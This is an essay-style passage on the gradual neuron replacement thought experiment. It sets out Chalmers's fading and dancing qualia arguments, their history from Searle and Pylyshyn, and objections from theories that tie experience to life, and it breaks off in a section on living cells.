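# Gradual neuron replacement and the claim that only living things have experience

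## The thought experiment and the theories it is aimed at

The neuron replacement argument is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind about whether experience depends on living tissue. A surgeon replaces one neuron in a person's brain with a silicon chip. The chip receives the same inputs as the neuron did and gives the outputs the neuron would have given, so the surrounding cells keep firing as before. The surgeon then replaces the remaining neurons one by one. At every stage the person walks, talks and complains of headaches just as she would have with her own neurons. She could see, hear and feel at the start, but philosophers disagree about what has happened to her experience by the end. The argument poses the greatest difficulty for theories that say only living things can have experience.

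Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, describes how the chips would work. Each chip has transducers, devices that convert electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal and sends out the result in electrical and chemical form. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, the surgeon can remove the transducers between them and join the chips by an ordinary digital link. As the patches of silicon grow, they involve biochemistry only at their edges, and in the last case it plays no essential part in the processing. If glial cells, the non-neuronal cells of the brain, matter to the processing, they are replaced too. Sense organs and muscles stay connected throughout. Chalmers calls the all-silicon system at the end of the series Robot, and a person partway through it Joe.

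### The terms

Experience means what it is like, from the inside, to see, hear or feel something; philosophers also call it phenomenal consciousness. A camera on a conveyor belt and a grocer can both sort ripe tomatoes from green ones, but presumably only the grocer experiences seeing them. Experience includes simple feelings. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, a paper on the biological basis of the mind, Godfrey-Smith includes thirst and the feeling of not having enough air, and wonders whether damage feels like anything to a squid. Qualia are the individual felt qualities of experience, such as the look of a red uniform or the throb of a headache.

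Functional organization is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever material the parts consist of. On Chalmers's definition, one specifies it by giving a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and rules for how each component's next state depends on the present states of all of them and on the input. For *n* components with states *s* and an input *x*, the rules have the form

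$$s_i(t+1) = f_i\big(s_1(t), \dots, s_n(t), x(t)\big)$$

with a similar rule for the outputs, and nothing else about the system enters into it. Take a staircase light with one switch upstairs and one downstairs, wired so that the lamp is on whenever the two switches are in different positions. An electrician builds it from copper. A plumber could build a fountain with two valves that follows the same table, and the fountain would have the functional organization of the light.

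Grain is how finely one describes the parts, states and timing of two systems when comparing them. Two watches that agree to the minute may be twenty seconds apart, so whether they show the same time depends on how precisely one compares them. A brain likewise has one organization at the level of its two hemispheres, another at the level of its neurons, and others at the molecular level. A functional duplicate of a system has the same functional organization at a stated grain, but may be built from something else. Robot is supposed to be a duplicate of the original person at the grain of neurons. The two must also be in corresponding states at the time. Otherwise, as Chalmers points out, his sleeping twin might count as his duplicate while sharing none of his experiences.

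Chalmers requires a description detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and he thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of the brain is probably detailed enough. That guess matters a good deal because defenders of life-based theories draw their strongest arguments from what happens inside and around neurons.

### Why tie experience to life

A life-based theory is any view on which a system must be alive, or consist of living parts, to have experience. Defenders of such theories disagree about what this requires. Some point to metabolism, the chemical activity by which a living thing takes in matter and energy to maintain itself. Others point to autopoiesis, the organization of a system that continually produces its own components and boundary, or to living neural tissue. In each case life is required but may not be enough, so a person can hold such a theory and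 deny that oak trees or bacteria feel anything. The more radical view that every living thing has at least a little experience is called biopsychism, a term the biologist Ernst Haeckel introduced in 1892. Godfrey-Smith does not dismiss biopsychism but works with a more modest view, on which experience requires living activity together with richer kinds of sensing and action.

Philosophers have long linked mind to life. Aristotle treated life as a sort of bridge between the physical and the mental. Descartes rejected that link by giving a mechanical account of living bodies, and Herbert Spencer, John Dewey and C. D. Broad each partly restored it. According to Godfrey-Smith, the rise of artificial intelligence did the most to remove life from accounts of the mind again in the twentieth century. Programs seemed able to do some of what minds do on machines that nobody considered alive, and philosophers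 began to use computation instead of life to connect the physical and the mental.

The simplest reason for linking experience to life is that, as Godfrey-Smith observes, every system that clearly has a mind is alive. So is nearly every contested candidate, the exceptions being sophisticated AI systems. The link also holds to some extent in the other direction, since even a single cell can, in a way, sense, remember and act to stay alive. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the chemicals around it now with those of a few seconds ago, then swims straight if conditions are improving and tumbles at random if they are getting worse. The known cases of minds are fairly weak evidence for a life-based theory, though, because those creatures also share carbon chemistry and a common ancestry. A sample in which these features always occur together cannot show which of them experience depends on, if any.

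Brain physiology gives a better reason. Godfrey-Smith argues that handling information and keeping the tissue going are harder to separate in a brain than processing and power supply are in a computer. His example is nitric oxide, a small molecule that diffuses through the brain and affects both the plasticity of synapses, the junctions between neurons, and the distribution of receptors there. It passes between neurons, but blood vessels and glial cells also release it and take it up. Neurons also change merely from use, so a neuron exposed repeatedly to the same stimulus does not repeat the same pattern of firing, and the brain can use that drift in learning. If signalling and self-maintenance are this entangled, describing the brain as a network of switches with a separate energy supply probably leaves out some of what it does.

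Another consideration is what it takes to be a subject. A digital camera senses and computes, but no outcome is better or worse for it. Even a simple organism, by contrast, controls its own boundary, maintains some states and avoids others. Godfrey-Smith thinks this gives the organism a minimal point of view, which he regards as a foundation for experience but less than experience itself. This makes life look like a natural place for experience to begin, but it does not show that experience could begin nowhere else.

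### Which kind of possibility

The claim that only living things *can* have experience could be about logical or natural possibility. A situation is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is naturally (or nomologically) possible if the actual laws of nature permit it. A spaceship that travels faster than light is logically possible but, as far as physicists know, naturally impossible.

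The replacement argument concerns natural possibility, or what the laws of nature allow. Chalmers grants that a silicon duplicate without experience is logically possible, because it can be described without contradiction. He denies that this bears on the dispute, just as a coherent description of a world without relativity is no evidence against Einstein. He wants to know which physical systems have experience in this world. That question remains open whether one thinks experience is wholly physical or something further that the laws of nature attach to physical systems, so philosophers of either view can accept or reject the argument.

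The two opposed positions are therefore claims about the laws of nature. Saad, in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness*, formulates a "biological requirement", which says that being conscious requires having biological states, at least as a matter of natural law. Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance opposes this. As Mogensen restates it in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, if a system has experiences in any world that the laws of nature allow, then any other system with the same fine-grained functional organization, in any such world, has qualitatively identical experiences, whatever it is made of.

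The two claims conflict only if the laws of nature allow a non-living system to have the same fine-grained organization as a conscious living one. If they don't, both claims could be true, because there would be no Robot to disagree about. Whether an engineer could ever build a prosthetic neuron matters much less. Chalmers concedes that the replacement might be technologically impossible, but says that a practical obstacle, such as a lack of room in the skull for the chip, would not affect the principle.

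### Three outcomes and a fourth answer

Suppose for now that the surgeon can do the work as described. The person at the start has vivid experience. Her brain has about a hundred billion neurons, and each step replaces one of them. The replacement series, the sequence of cases from the fully biological brain to the fully silicon one, therefore has about a hundred billion steps. There are three possibilities for what happens to experience along the way.

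It can continue to the end. In that case Robot has experience, and any theory that requires living neurons is false. (A theory that requires only a living body around the brain may survive, at least until the surgeon starts on the body.)

Experience could fade gradually as neurons are replaced, a possibility Chalmers calls "fading qualia." Reds would turn paler and the noise of the crowd would sink to a murmur, until at some late stage the person experienced nothing. Because functional organization stays the same, the person would keep saying the same things throughout. Joe, Chalmers's example of someone halfway through the process, would still praise the bright uniforms.

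Alternatively, experience can stop abruptly. In this case, called "suddenly disappearing qualia", experience goes from vivid to completely absent when one more neuron is replaced.

A life-based theorist who accepts the set-up and thinks experience requires living neurons has to say that experience either fades or stops. The two could be combined, with vision going out at one step and hearing at another, but that seems to take on the difficulties of both. Some philosophers would add that experience could end without ending at any exact point, as a man can go bald without the loss of any one hair making him bald. The three outcomes also concern only whether experience is present and how rich it is. Silicon might give the person experiences as vivid as before but different in kind, such as blue where there used to be red, and Chalmers needs a separate argument to deal with that.

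Performing the operation would not reveal which outcome had occurred. A functional duplicate gives the same reports as the original, so the patient would say that everything looked normal whether experience had continued, half faded, or disappeared. The argument must therefore rest on comparing how believable each outcome is and what else one must accept with it.

The fourth answer is to reject the set-up. Godfrey-Smith argues that no silicon part can do everything a neuron does, so the surgeon never produces a functional duplicate and the question of what a duplicate would feel does not arise. As chips replace neurons, the patient's internal workings increasingly differ from the original, and so does her behaviour, if examined closely enough. He concludes that we need not attribute human experience to the resulting system. His objection to silicon is about what it does, and he accepts that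 his view is a kind of functionalism, one that counts the fine-grained activities of living cells among the functions that matter.

### The case before 1995

The neuron replacement thought experiment came out of a debate about meaning. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the Chinese Room argument. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room, using a rule book to manipulate Chinese symbols. The man hands out answers that a Chinese speaker would accept, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for a mind. In a later summary, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Chinese Room Argument*, he added that describing the program leaves out the brain's biological powers to cause cognitive processes.

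*The 'causal power' of machines* (Pylyshyn, 1980), a commentary on Searle's paper, imagines integrated circuits gradually replacing your brain cells, each keeping the input-output function of the cell it replaces. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would in all likelihood go on speaking exactly as you do now, except that "you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". He found this astonishing and expected his readers to agree. He also pressed Searle to say whether cells, protein molecules or atoms were the level that mattered, since the workings at any of these levels could be simulated in a material Searle would consider wrong. Searle had compared the mind's powers with lactation. Pylyshyn replied that milk is a substance with a chemical definition, and asked whether one could also test for meaning by titrating brain tissue.

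Pylyshyn's passage is funny and good, but it illustrates a consequence of Searle's view more than it gives a reason to reject it. It is also about intentionality, the capacity of words and thoughts to be about things. Pylyshyn said openly that psychologists who shared his views had set aside the question of felt experience.

In a reply in The New York Review of Books, Searle has since denied ever holding that a computer would lack consciousness because it consists of transistors. He says that brains cause consciousness, so anything else that causes it must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. Taken literally, this allows a non-living system with the right powers to be conscious, so his view is at most close to that of the life-based theorists. His opponents have still used the replacement case against him, because he denies that copying the pattern of neuron firings is enough for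 consciousness.

Two of them did so in the next few years. Steven Savitt's 1982 commentary, "Searle's Demon and the Brain Simulator Reply", is part of the dispute over the brain simulator, an imagined machine that reproduces the firing of every neuron in a real brain. Searle held that such a machine would copy the wrong features of the brain. Cuda (1985), in *Against Neural Chauvinism*, moved the argument from meaning to conscious states. In his version, homunculi, tiny people who each do the job of one cell, replace the neurons of a man called Fred over roughly a trillion operations. Cuda aimed the case at physicalists who, like Searle, reject functionalism, the view that a state's causal role makes it the mental state it is. He also considered an opponent who insists that one particular operation, the *m*th, leaves an unconscious robot in Fred's place, the same abrupt ending that appears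 in Chalmers's later scheme.

In his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes the replacement of a brain by machinery as something a person might look forward to. According to Özkural's *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2018), Moravec concluded that conscious experience would not change. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, came to a similar view. He reasoned that a full functional copy of a brain would claim to be conscious, and he saw no reason to think it was lying.

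Özkural finds Minsky's argument quite convincing but notices a gap. The felt states might accompany the electrical signals while being physically distinct from them, in which case a copy of the signals could lack the feelings. Such a copy could sincerely but mistakenly claim to have feelings, and Minsky's argument does not rule this out. Chalmers's case against fading qualia depends on whether a rational person could be that badly mistaken about her own experience while she was still having some.

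## The case that experience survives replacement

Chalmers turned to neuron replacement because he thought philosophers on both sides had got stuck trading intuitions. Critics of functionalism often described an outlandish system with the brain's functional organization and asked whether anyone could believe that it felt anything. In the best-known example, from the philosopher Ned Block, the people of China each do the job of one neuron, with radio links in place of synapses. It sounds bizarre that this system could produce a headache, but Chalmers answers that it sounds equally bizarre that a hundred billion neurons could produce one, and they do. Since intuition fails in the one case anybody can check, it is a poor guide to the others.

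In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers added an argument from simplicity. In people, experience goes together with what he calls awareness, which means roughly that information is available to guide what a person does and says. The simplest law that fits this is that awareness always brings experience with it. In his view, adding "but only in living things" complicates the law needlessly, as if Newton had written that every action has an equal and opposite reaction unless the objects are made of gold. The argument is, as Chalmers says, somewhat tentative. Physicists have watched gold obey Newton's law, but nobody has been able to check whether a non-living system with a person's organization has experience. A law restricted to living things fits every confirmed case equally well, though it needs one more clause.

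He hoped to do better with the replacement series. People's intuitions about Robot differ, but the series connects Robot to an ordinary person, so an opponent has to say what the systems in between experience.

### The argument in seven lines

Chalmers calls it "absent qualia" when a functional duplicate of a conscious being has no experience at all. In *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a handout for a philosophy course, Speaks (2018) reduces the argument to two premises: if absent qualia are possible, then so are fading qualia, and fading qualia are not possible. This summary is accurate but too short to show where a life-based theorist might object. Here is a longer version, in which "possible" means possible under the laws of nature.

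1. Robot is possible: a system of silicon chips could have the same fine-grained functional organization as Chalmers.
2. If Robot is possible, so is a series of systems between Chalmers and Robot, in which neighbours differ by one neuron and every member has that same organization.
3. Chalmers has vivid experience. If Robot has none, then somewhere along the series experience either disappears suddenly or fades.
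4. Experience does not disappear suddenly.
5. If experience fades, some system in the series is conscious and rational but systematically wrong about what it is experiencing.
6. No conscious, rational being whose faculties are in order is systematically wrong in that way.
7. Therefore Robot has experience.

Anyone using the argument against a life-based theory needs line 1, though Chalmers does not, because organizational invariance covers only duplicates that are possible under the laws of nature. The argument depends most on lines 4 and 6, which are both judgements about what is plausible.

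Line 2 involves the engineering. A chip at the edge of a growing patch of silicon still needs transducers where it meets living neurons, and an effector to release the right chemicals in return. The effector may have to store some of those chemicals. Chalmers thinks a very small stock will do, because the chip has to match the neuron for only a few seconds, long enough for someone to watch a pass and form an opinion about it. The links between chips copy the ones in Robot, so the system at the end of the series is essentially a copy of Robot.

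Chalmers's argument does not depend on how the chip produces its output. The chip may simulate the processes inside the neuron or look up the output for each input in a table, as long as it affects its neighbours as the neuron would have. This asks theorists who tie experience to life to concede a lot, because it treats everything that goes on inside a neuron as mattering only through its effects on other cells. Chalmers allows that the right level of detail might be finer than the neuron, and says that the argument would then work in the same way with smaller parts.

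### Why experience would not stop at a single neuron

Suppose that the system with fifty billion and one neurons has a full, bright view of the game and the system with fifty billion experiences nothing, so that one neuron makes the whole difference. Chalmers thinks this is close to bizarre, mainly because of the form of natural laws. In every known fundamental law, when one quantity depends on another continuous quantity, a small enough change in the second produces only a small change in the first. He argues that even the sensitive systems of nonlinear dynamics conform to this. A law under which a whole field of experience vanished with one neuron would contain a brute discontinuity found nowhere else in nature.

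He adds that any cut-off would be arbitrary. Nothing about silicon or neurons suggests why experience would stop when half the neurons have been replaced rather than a quarter.

The sudden cut-off looks even less plausible if the surgeon replaces the neuron at which experience would stop bit by bit instead of all at once. If experience still stops abruptly, then replacing a few particular molecules makes the difference between a man seeing a basketball game and seeing nothing. Otherwise, his experience dims as that one neuron is replaced, which makes this a case of fading. A theorist who says that experience depends on whether the cell is alive faces the same choice, because a surgeon could presumably take a cell from living to non-living a few molecules at a time.

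In the 1995 paper Chalmers also imagined switching back and forth between the crucial neuron and its chip, so that experience blinked in and out. He seems to have found this absurd in itself, but Mogensen points out that it may not be. Some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary experience consists of separate frames with gaps between them, and nobody would notice the gaps because no one is there to notice during them. The blinking therefore adds little to the case that experience survives replacement. The discontinuity still counts against the idea that replacing one neuron could end experience, though how much depends on how confident one is that laws about experience resemble the laws of physics. Chalmers accepts that he cannot disprove this idea and claims only that it starts out with very low plausibility.

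He denies that a rich experience could disappear when one last neuron is replaced, but he leaves open whether a very faint one could.

### Joe at the basketball game

The remaining possibility is that experience fades as neurons are replaced. Chalmers asks the reader to picture him at a basketball game, with fans shouting around him, the smell of junk food in the air, bright red and yellow uniforms on the court and a throbbing headache. Joe, the system halfway along the series of replacements, is in the same situation. If experience fades, Joe's is much degraded but not gone.

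It is hard to say what Joe's experience would be like. The red might have become a tepid pink and the yellow a murky brown, or both might have darkened almost to black, and there are probably ways of fading that no one can imagine. Chalmers thinks that, however it happens, Joe's experiences must lose their brightness and some of their fine distinctions before they vanish. If all the brightness or all the distinctions lasted until a single moment, that would be sudden disappearance again. So he supposes that Joe sees faded pink, hears a distant rumble in place of the crowd, and has only the mildest twinge where his headache should be.

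Joe says none of this. He has the same functional organization as Chalmers, so he exclaims over the bright uniforms and may well complain about the noise. If what someone believes depends only on how their cognitive system functions, Joe also believes everything Chalmers believes, so he is sincere. Chalmers writes that Joe is "utterly out of touch with his conscious experience" and cannot get back in touch with it.

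Chalmers grants in a note that a change in the meaning of Joe's words may explain away part of his error. Perhaps "bright red experience", when Joe says it, now refers to the pink experiences that red things give him, in which case he is less wrong to say he is having one. But this doesn't explain his reports of distinctions that his experience no longer contains. Joe looks at two jerseys and reports that one is slightly more orange than the other. His eyes and brain do tell them apart, and he could sort a pile of such jerseys correctly. But by hypothesis the two look exactly the same to him, and no change in the meaning of "red" makes it true that they look different.

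Robot would also be wrong about these things if he had no experience. Chalmers does not count that against his opponents, because there would then be no conscious subject to be mistaken. But Joe is conscious. He reasons well, is not deluded and is paying attention to the game, yet he is wrong about everything he feels. Chalmers says that all the conscious beings we know of can form roughly accurate judgements about their experience if they have the necessary concepts and are neither distracted nor irrational. If Joe were possible, consciousness could diverge from cognition in a way that no known case suggests.

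Real cases in which experience fades or goes missing fit this pattern. A person dropping off to sleep loses her experience gradually, but she also stops reacting to the room and does not insist that she is wide awake. A dog has poorer colour experience than a human being, and correspondingly cannot tell as many colours apart. In blindsight, which follows damage to the visual part of the brain, patients can guess correctly about objects that they report not seeing. Philosophers have offered it as a case of normal function without experience, but Chalmers replies that the function is far from normal. The patients cannot use the visual information directly in the way other people do, and researchers noticed something odd about them for exactly that reason. (Patients who are blind and deny it are a harder case. Chalmers sets them aside because their capacity to form beliefs has been damaged.)

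This is respectable evidence for line 6, but every being whose judgements about its own experience have proved roughly reliable has had a brain of living cells. Someone who already thinks that living cells matter can accept the pattern but say that it holds only for brains like ours, and that Joe no longer has one. Known minds were weak evidence for the life-based theory because so many features occur together in them, and the same problem weakens the evidence for line 6. Even so, Chalmers's opponent has to believe that a person can be rational and conscious yet deluded in this particular way, and there is no known example of such a person.

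The argument may prove too much. If experience survives a series of small changes from a brain to any functional duplicate, it might also survive a series of small changes to any system that merely behaves like a person. Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything said so far, and hardly anyone believes that such a machine has experience. Chalmers replies that there is no obvious way to turn a brain into that machine through tiny changes that preserve behaviour, and that an abrupt loss of experience would be much easier to accept if the changes were large. He adds that a being that only behaves like a person may not make the same judgements as a person, just as an actor playing a man in agony does not judge that he is in agony. The argument against fading depends on Joe really making the mistaken judgements, so it applies only where the internal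 organization stays the same.

### The red apple and the switch

Even if Robot has experience, it might differ from Chalmers's. Where Chalmers sees red, Robot might see blue and call it "red", a case philosophers call inverted qualia. The fading argument does not rule this out, because a half-silicon person in between would not be systematically wrong about his experience. He might see purple, or some colour that nobody else has seen, while still seeing differences where he reports differences and strong colours where he reports strong colours. Chalmers therefore needs another argument against inverted qualia.

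He supposes, again for the sake of argument, that inverted qualia are possible, and imagines himself and his silicon duplicate looking at a red apple. One has a red experience and the other a blue one. He then divides the change from one to the other into ten steps, each replacing a tenth of the brain. Whether experience changes smoothly or abruptly along the way, at least one pair of neighbours in the series must have noticeably different experiences, meaning that a single person who had both could tell them apart.

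The reasoning is easy to put in symbols, though Chalmers gives it in words. Let $e_0$ be the experience of the fully biological system, $e_1$ that of the system with 10 percent silicon, and so on up to $e_{10}$, and let $d$ measure how different two experiences are. If differences add up in the way that distances do, then

$$d(e_0, e_{10}) \le d(e_0, e_1) + d(e_1, e_2) + \dots + d(e_9, e_{10}).$$

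If a person could notice none of the ten steps from red to blue, the two colours would differ by at most ten times the largest difference that a person would fail to notice. But ten changes that small lead from one shade of red only to a slightly different shade of red, so at least one of the ten steps must be noticeable.

Chalmers imagines that he is one member of that pair and calls the other Bill. They are physically identical except that Bill has a silicon circuit where Chalmers has a small region of neurons. In this example, Chalmers sees the apple as red and Bill sees it as blue.

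Next the surgeon builds a circuit just like Bill's and installs it in Chalmers's head as a backup. It receives the same signals as the region it duplicates, so it stays in sync with that region, but it sends nothing to the rest of the brain. Chalmers presumably still sees red, because the circuit contributes so little to his processing. The surgeon also installs a switch. When she flips it, the silicon circuit's outputs replace those of the neurons. Chalmers is now physically the same as Bill in everything that matters to his processing, though he still has the disconnected neurons. Bill sees blue, so Chalmers should see blue too.

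She flips the switch back, and the apple looks red to him again. She can repeat this as often as she likes, making the colours "dance" before his eyes, yet he notices nothing. The two circuits have the same functional organization, so the rest of his brain receives exactly what it would have received had she left the switch alone. He does not react or even lose his train of thought, since any such effect would show that the circuits were not duplicates. This is true even if he is staring at the apple with his full attention while it turns from red to blue and back.

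Chalmers finds this incredible. He relies on the principle that, for a rational and attentive person, "when one's experiences change significantly, one can notice the change". He defends this principle by pointing out that the molecules in a person's neurons change from moment to moment while the neurons keep doing the same job. If experience depended on such details, everyone's experiences of colour might, as far as anyone could tell, be changing all the time. We dismiss that idea because we trust ourselves to notice such changes, and someone who accepts dancing qualia has given up that trust.

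This last point is less damaging to life-based theories than to other views on which the brain's material matters. Chalmers says there is no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should affect experience when replacing molecules inside a neuron does not. A defender of metabolism can reply that a cell replacing its own molecules is doing what living things do, and a chip in its place is not. That reply removes the worry about everyday experience, but it does not explain how a man could fail to see an apple change colour while he is looking at it.

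One objector tries to make dancing qualia look possible by imagining that a person's wires are crossed so that red light puts the central visual areas into the state that blue light used to cause. Everything downstream is then rewired so that the person behaves as before, though his experience would surely change. Chalmers doubts that any simple rewiring could preserve behaviour, because the central areas send out memories, motor commands and much else, and these don't come in neat "red" and "blue" versions that could be swapped. He also notes that the rewiring would preserve behaviour without preserving functional organization. He imagines that he would notice the change in such a case and feel as if a puppeteer were interfering with his actions.

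The switching argument works equally well against absent qualia. If experience dwindles to nothing along the series, then two systems in it must differ noticeably in how vivid their experience is, and the surgeon can make one person alternate between vivid and tepid experience without his noticing. In the 1990s Chalmers considered this stronger than the fading argument about Joe, because he found dancing qualia "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept". Mogensen reports that Chalmers now considers the fading argument stronger. The new ranking has some merit. To notice the switch, a person must compare the present with a moment ago, which people are surprisingly bad at in some conditions, whereas Joe is mistaken about what he is experiencing now.

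### The loopholes

Chalmers lists several possibilities that the switch does not exclude, including that a difference in speed changes experience. If a duplicate runs a thousand times faster than a brain, the surgeon cannot connect part of it to someone's brain and expect the rest to work normally. She could slow the duplicate down first, but the argument does not rule out that the change of speed itself altered the colours it experiences. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could do this when nothing else could.

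A person's history raises a similar difficulty. Of two people who are physically identical now, one might see red where the other sees green because they were born in different hemispheres, and flipping a switch cannot change where someone was born. Chalmers grants that history affects experience by leaving traces in the brain, but here it would have to affect experience without leaving any, which he finds hard to believe. A life-based theorist who thinks it matters that an organism grew, or that its ancestors evolved, might find the idea more attractive than he does. But it would not help her show that Robot has no experience, because a replacement series can vary history as well as material, and the fading argument then applies.

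The argument also has trouble ruling out very small inversions. Suppose a duplicate sees a marginally darker red than the original. The surgeon could spread that difference over ten steps, each too small to notice. Larger steps would help, but if she replaced half the brain at once, one might say that a new person had come into being, who would naturally notice no change. Chalmers thinks replacing a fifth or a quarter of the brain at once might be safe, but that still allows inversions small enough to divide into four or five unnoticeable parts. His better reply is that colour experience probably depends mainly on a small area of the visual cortex. If so, the surgeon can replace that whole area in one step, and the argument then rules out even the mildest noticeable inversion. Chalmers is willing to accept that inversions too slight to notice remain possible.

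Finally, colours at the edge of the visual field might dance without anyone noticing, because people can miss changes in things they are not attending to. In experiments from the mid-1990s, viewers missed quite significant changes made to a picture during a brief interruption if they were not concentrating on the features that changed. To use this against the argument, an opponent would have to say that experience depends on material at the edge of attention and only on organization at the centre. A green experience that had turned red in the corner of one's eye would presumably turn back as soon as one looked at it. This position is consistent, but I cannot think of a reason to hold it except to escape the argument.

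### From chips to crowds

The argument doesn't depend on silicon, and Chalmers applies it to Block's nation. He imagines replacing neurons one at a time with tiny people who each do one neuron's job. The people could also be full-sized and stand outside the head, using radios. In the book, chips replace the neurons first. The surgeon then enlarges Robot's circuitry until it covers many square miles and slows it to a pace people can manage, and people replace the chips one by one. At every stage the organization stays the same, so experience must survive, fade or suddenly stop, and he thinks the last two are no more plausible here than before. He concludes that the nation as a whole would have experience.

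Chalmers says that simulating a brain would take ten or a hundred times the population of China. He also suggests that these people would have to work about a million times faster to keep pace with a brain. Without that speedup, a groan that lasts one second in a person would take the nation more than eleven days.

Patricia and Paul Churchland objected that no population could be large enough, because the retina can receive around $10^{30{,}000{,}000}$ different patterns of light and each pattern would need its own person. Chalmers replied that people can represent a pattern jointly. The retina has about $10^8$ cells, so $10^8$ people are enough, one for each cell, just as eight people holding up black or white cards can show 256 different patterns.

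Others have worried that if organization is all that counts, some economy or pail of water might have the right organization by accident and be conscious. Chalmers works out how lucky that would be. Take a system with a billion parts that each have ten states. It has $10^{10^9}$ possible overall states, and for each of them the organization lays down which state must come next. A system that moved at random would get any one of these transitions right with a probability of 1 in $10^{10^9}$, and to have the organization it must get all of them right, with a probability of about

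$$\left(\frac{1}{10^{10^9}}\right)^{10^{10^9}}.$$

Even that is too generous, because each state would also have to lead to the right successor whenever it came up. One has some freedom in how to divide a system into parts, but not nearly enough to overcome these odds.

Chalmers then imagines the people in the crowd taking over one another's jobs, recording each component's state on paper, until one person does all the work. This resembles Searle's Chinese Room. Chalmers accepts that if the system of marks on paper has the same causal organization as the original brain, it has the same experiences. He does not expect the person doing the work to share them, since that person only keeps the process going.

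People who find this absurd can run the argument in reverse. If they are more certain that a heap of paper feels nothing than that a rational person could not be as wrong as Joe, they should conclude that Joe can be that wrong. Chalmers would reply that intuitions about strange systems have a poor record. That is true, but his own case rests partly on how strange Joe seems. The crowd is also an odd example for life-based theories, since all its parts are alive. A theorist who requires only living parts could not object to the crowd for lacking them, but would have to object to the paper, or to the water pipes that Searle once proposed.

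### A law, and a plausibility argument

Chalmers argues that experience and functional organization are linked by law, so that in this world any system with the right organization has the corresponding kind of experience. He does not conclude that the two are the same thing, and he calls his view nonreductive functionalism. Some physicalists can accept it, but Chalmers is a property dualist, who thinks that experience is something beyond the physical features of the world.

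The arguments have two limits. First, they do not show that a system with the usual organization but without the usual experience would be a contradiction, because Joe and the dancing colours are coherent ideas, however unlikely. Second, even if they did show this, it would follow only that two systems with the same organization must be alike in experience. To conclude that Robot has any experience, we must also start from the fact that some human being with that organization has experience, which we know from our own case and cannot deduce from a description of the brain.

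Chalmers also does not regard the principle of organizational invariance as a basic law. He thinks it would be odd for a fundamental law to involve anything as complicated as the organization of a brain, and he expects the principle to follow from simpler laws that nobody has found. The principle also leaves open which organizations produce experience, and by itself it is consistent with the view that only the organization of Chalmers's own brain does. He therefore adds that one could also gradually change a person's organization while leaving the person rational and mostly right about their experience, so similar systems probably have experience too. He says this supports some of the ambitions of artificial intelligence because it removes an objection to conscious machines in general, though it does not show that any given machine is conscious.

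Chalmers repeatedly calls his whole argument a plausibility argument and compares it with Schrödinger's cat, the imaginary animal that is both alive and dead on some readings of quantum mechanics. The cat doesn't refute any interpretation of the theory, but every interpretation has to account for it, which is easier for some than for others. He says an opponent may go on believing in absent qualia, but will find that view harder to defend than she expected.

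### Where a life-based theorist can object

Someone who thinks that silicon cannot do what living cells do denies line 1 and says that Robot is impossible. She can then accept organizational invariance and still hold that only living things have experience. She could instead allow Robot but deny line 2, arguing that chips and neurons could never work together in one brain. That position seems weaker, because it accepts a complete functional duplicate without explaining why the duplicate's experience should depend on whether the intermediate cases exist.

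If she accepts the series and says that experience fades, she has to deny line 6 and accept that a rational, conscious person can be as wrong as Joe. Searle tried to avoid this by denying line 5. In his version, the patient knows he is going blind but cannot make his mouth say so. Chalmers answers that a brain with unchanged organization could not hold this new belief. Either way, the dancing argument means she must also accept that someone can watch a colour change and not notice.

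A theorist who thinks that experience ends abruptly denies line 4 and accepts a discontinuous law of nature. Mogensen explores the possibility that, partway along the series, it becomes indeterminate whether the person has any experience at all. This denies line 3, since experience then neither fades nor stops at a definite point. Chalmers's version of the dancing argument against absent qualia is less effective against this view, because he uses it to rule out fading, which this view does not involve.

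Theorists who think experience requires a living body but not a living brain may be able to accept all seven lines. If Robot's body still breathes, digests and heals, he is arguably a living thing with an artificial brain.

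## Which living thing has to stay alive: the cell, the brain or the organism

When the surgeon has replaced the last neuron, Robot still has a heart, lungs and a liver made of living cells. Chalmers's argument does not depend on whether that body is alive, but this matters to someone who thinks only living things have experience. If a living body provides all the life that experience requires, the surgeon never removes it, and the argument does not count against her theory. If every neuron has to be alive, the surgeon starts removing the required life with the first chip.

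Saad's biological requirement, that experience requires biological states, does not specify whether the cell, the brain or the organism has to stay alive. He worded it to follow from every theory that rules out experience in AI systems on purely biological grounds. Biological reductionism identifies each experience with a biological state. Biological supervenience requires only that each experience have a biological base, meaning a physical state that guarantees the experience under the laws of nature and has no smaller part that would guarantee it alone. On hybrid views, the base is only partly biological, for example a way of sharing information combined with a living body. On tethering views, the base is a functional state that only living things can have under the laws of nature. The requirement is weaker than biological supervenience because it does not claim that any biological state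 is enough for experience.

That suits Saad's purpose, which is to sort evidence about AI, but it makes the requirement very easy for a neuron-replacement patient to meet. Robot has a living liver, and a liver is always in some biological state. Taken literally, the requirement allows Robot to have experience for as long as the surgeon leaves the rest of his body alone. Saad was not writing about patients like Robot. Anyone who wants to use his requirement against the replacement argument has to specify which biological state matters.

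Evidence from ordinary brains will not easily settle that. Saad notes that even a perfect match in humans between experience and some neural state would leave the question open, because the function of that state might match experience equally well. He also imagines researchers discovering that experience requires a certain kind of recurrent processing, in which signals loop back to earlier stages, and that only brains and AI systems that emulate brains carry it out. That finding would tie experience more closely to brains, but it would also make experience in machines more likely. Saad counts such cases as an imperfection in his requirement, since a finding can support the requirement while also supporting what it is meant to exclude.

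### Living cells

The case for the cell starts from how differently cells and machines work. Godfrey-Smith describes metabolism as a set of chemical processes that take place in water at a scale of nanometres, where water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The force of these collisions is much greater than any the cell's own parts can exert. The cell works by biasing random motion so that, on average, it produces useful results. All of this activity serves to keep the cell going. Godfrey-Smith thinks that a device running the same logical operations, with no metabolism for them to serve, would be a different sort of thing.

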